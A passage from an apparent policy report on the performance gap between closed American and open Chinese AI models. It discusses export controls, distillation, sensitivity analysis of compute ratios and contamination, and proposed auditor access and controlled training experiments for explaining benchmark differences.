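Evidence about how the export controls work would help more than another measurement of the gap. An earlier CSIS paper, *Securing the AGI Laurel*, judged that China, despite a large overall disadvantage, had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000. It projected that a single leading model would need millions of chips by 2030 if trends continued. If that is right, the controls could have little effect on the biggest training runs at first and a large effect later.

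Analysts also disagree about why Chinese developers release their weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, call the government's support for open weights a deliberate response to constraints, including a shortage of compute. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, leaves open whether the approach reflects preference or necessity. Easing export controls might lead to more closed Chinese models if the shortage caused the open strategy, but it might not if Chinese developers prefer openness anyway.

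Restrictions on distillation raise the same problem. A White House memorandum from April 2026 said that models distilled without permission appear to match the originals on some benchmarks but do not match their full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's cyber capabilities. A government deciding whether to restrict distillation would need to know how far Chinese models would fall behind without it, and neither source provides that figure.

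### How large a hidden difference would have to be

An evaluator who lacks the records to prove an explanation can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate what would overturn it. Suppose someone claims that GPT-5.5 beats GLM-5.2 because OpenAI has better data or methods. The obvious rival explanation is compute, and the conversion from the 15-point gap example gives the compute ratio that would produce the whole difference.

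The table applies this to four of CAISI's tests, using the slopes that Mertens and colleagues estimated for all models (0.79) and for large models (0.47).

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | Gap in logits | Compute ratio at 0.79 | Compute ratio at 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.0% | 75.3% | 0.34 | 3 | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.69 | 8 | 30 |
| ExploitBench | 40.7% | 21.4% | 0.92 | 15 | 95 |
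| PortBench | 78.0% | 41.7% | 1.60 | 110 | 2,700 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the claim about data or methods fails if OpenAI used three to five times as much compute as Z.ai, which is easy to believe. On PortBench, it fails only if OpenAI used at least 110 times as much. A difference that large is possible, since Epoch AI's compute estimates for Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 differ by a factor of about 120. Both thresholds are rough because the slopes used to calculate them come from a different test and from models that did not reason before answering.

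A stronger claim is easier to disprove. In the example of an 80% closed model and a 65% open one, the whole gap is equivalent to a factor of 9.4 in compute. The claim that data explain *most* of that gap is false if the closed developer's advantages in compute and recipe are together worth more than the square root of 9.4, or about 3.1.

Evaluators can do a similar calculation for contamination. Suppose the closed model would have scored s on a clean test, and always answers correctly when it has seen the question. To raise its score to S, the share of questions it must have seen is

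q = (S − s) / (1 − s).

If s is 65% and S is 80%, then q is 0.15 / 0.35, or 43%. For contamination to explain the whole gap, almost half the test would have to be in the training data. If the model had seen fewer questions, contamination could still explain part of the gap.

### What further access would allow

Evaluators could calculate the compute ratio and compare it with these thresholds if they had both models' parameter and token counts. Disclosure laws do not require companies to publish those counts, but a company could show them to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could then state, for example, that the ratio was below 3, without revealing either model's compute. That would be enough to reject some explanations based on scale.

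CAISI already has some access that the public lacks. It tested the capabilities of versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview without their product-level filters. Its official tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, and a broader agreement could let auditors search the training data for test questions, or give a closed model the same practice as an open one before testing both. They could then measure how much of the gap came from contamination or familiarity with the test.

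As a more modest change, Michaelov and colleagues suggest that developers offer the language model by itself, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, and commit to keeping old versions available. This would make comparisons between models more reliable, but it would not show why one model outperforms another.

To find the causes, somebody has to train models that combine the closed model's data, scale and recipe with the open model's. Three factors with two versions each give 2³ = 8 combinations. The existing closed and open models cover two, which leaves six to train. If the open model is fully open, the closed developer could train all six, because the open data and recipe are public. Comparing all eight models would also show whether the value of better data depends on scale or recipe.

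Three of the six runs would use the closed model's scale and could be extremely expensive. The public data might also contain too few tokens for that scale, so the developer would have to repeat some of it. It would be cheaper to run the experiment at several smaller sizes and see whether the effects grow or shrink as the models get larger. An auditor should choose the runs in advance so that the developer can't publish only the flattering ones. The developer should also repeat some runs with different seeds.

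The results would support a claim such as "in models of up to 30 billion parameters, our data improved performance as much as tripling the compute would have". Applying that figure to a much larger closed model would still be extrapolation.
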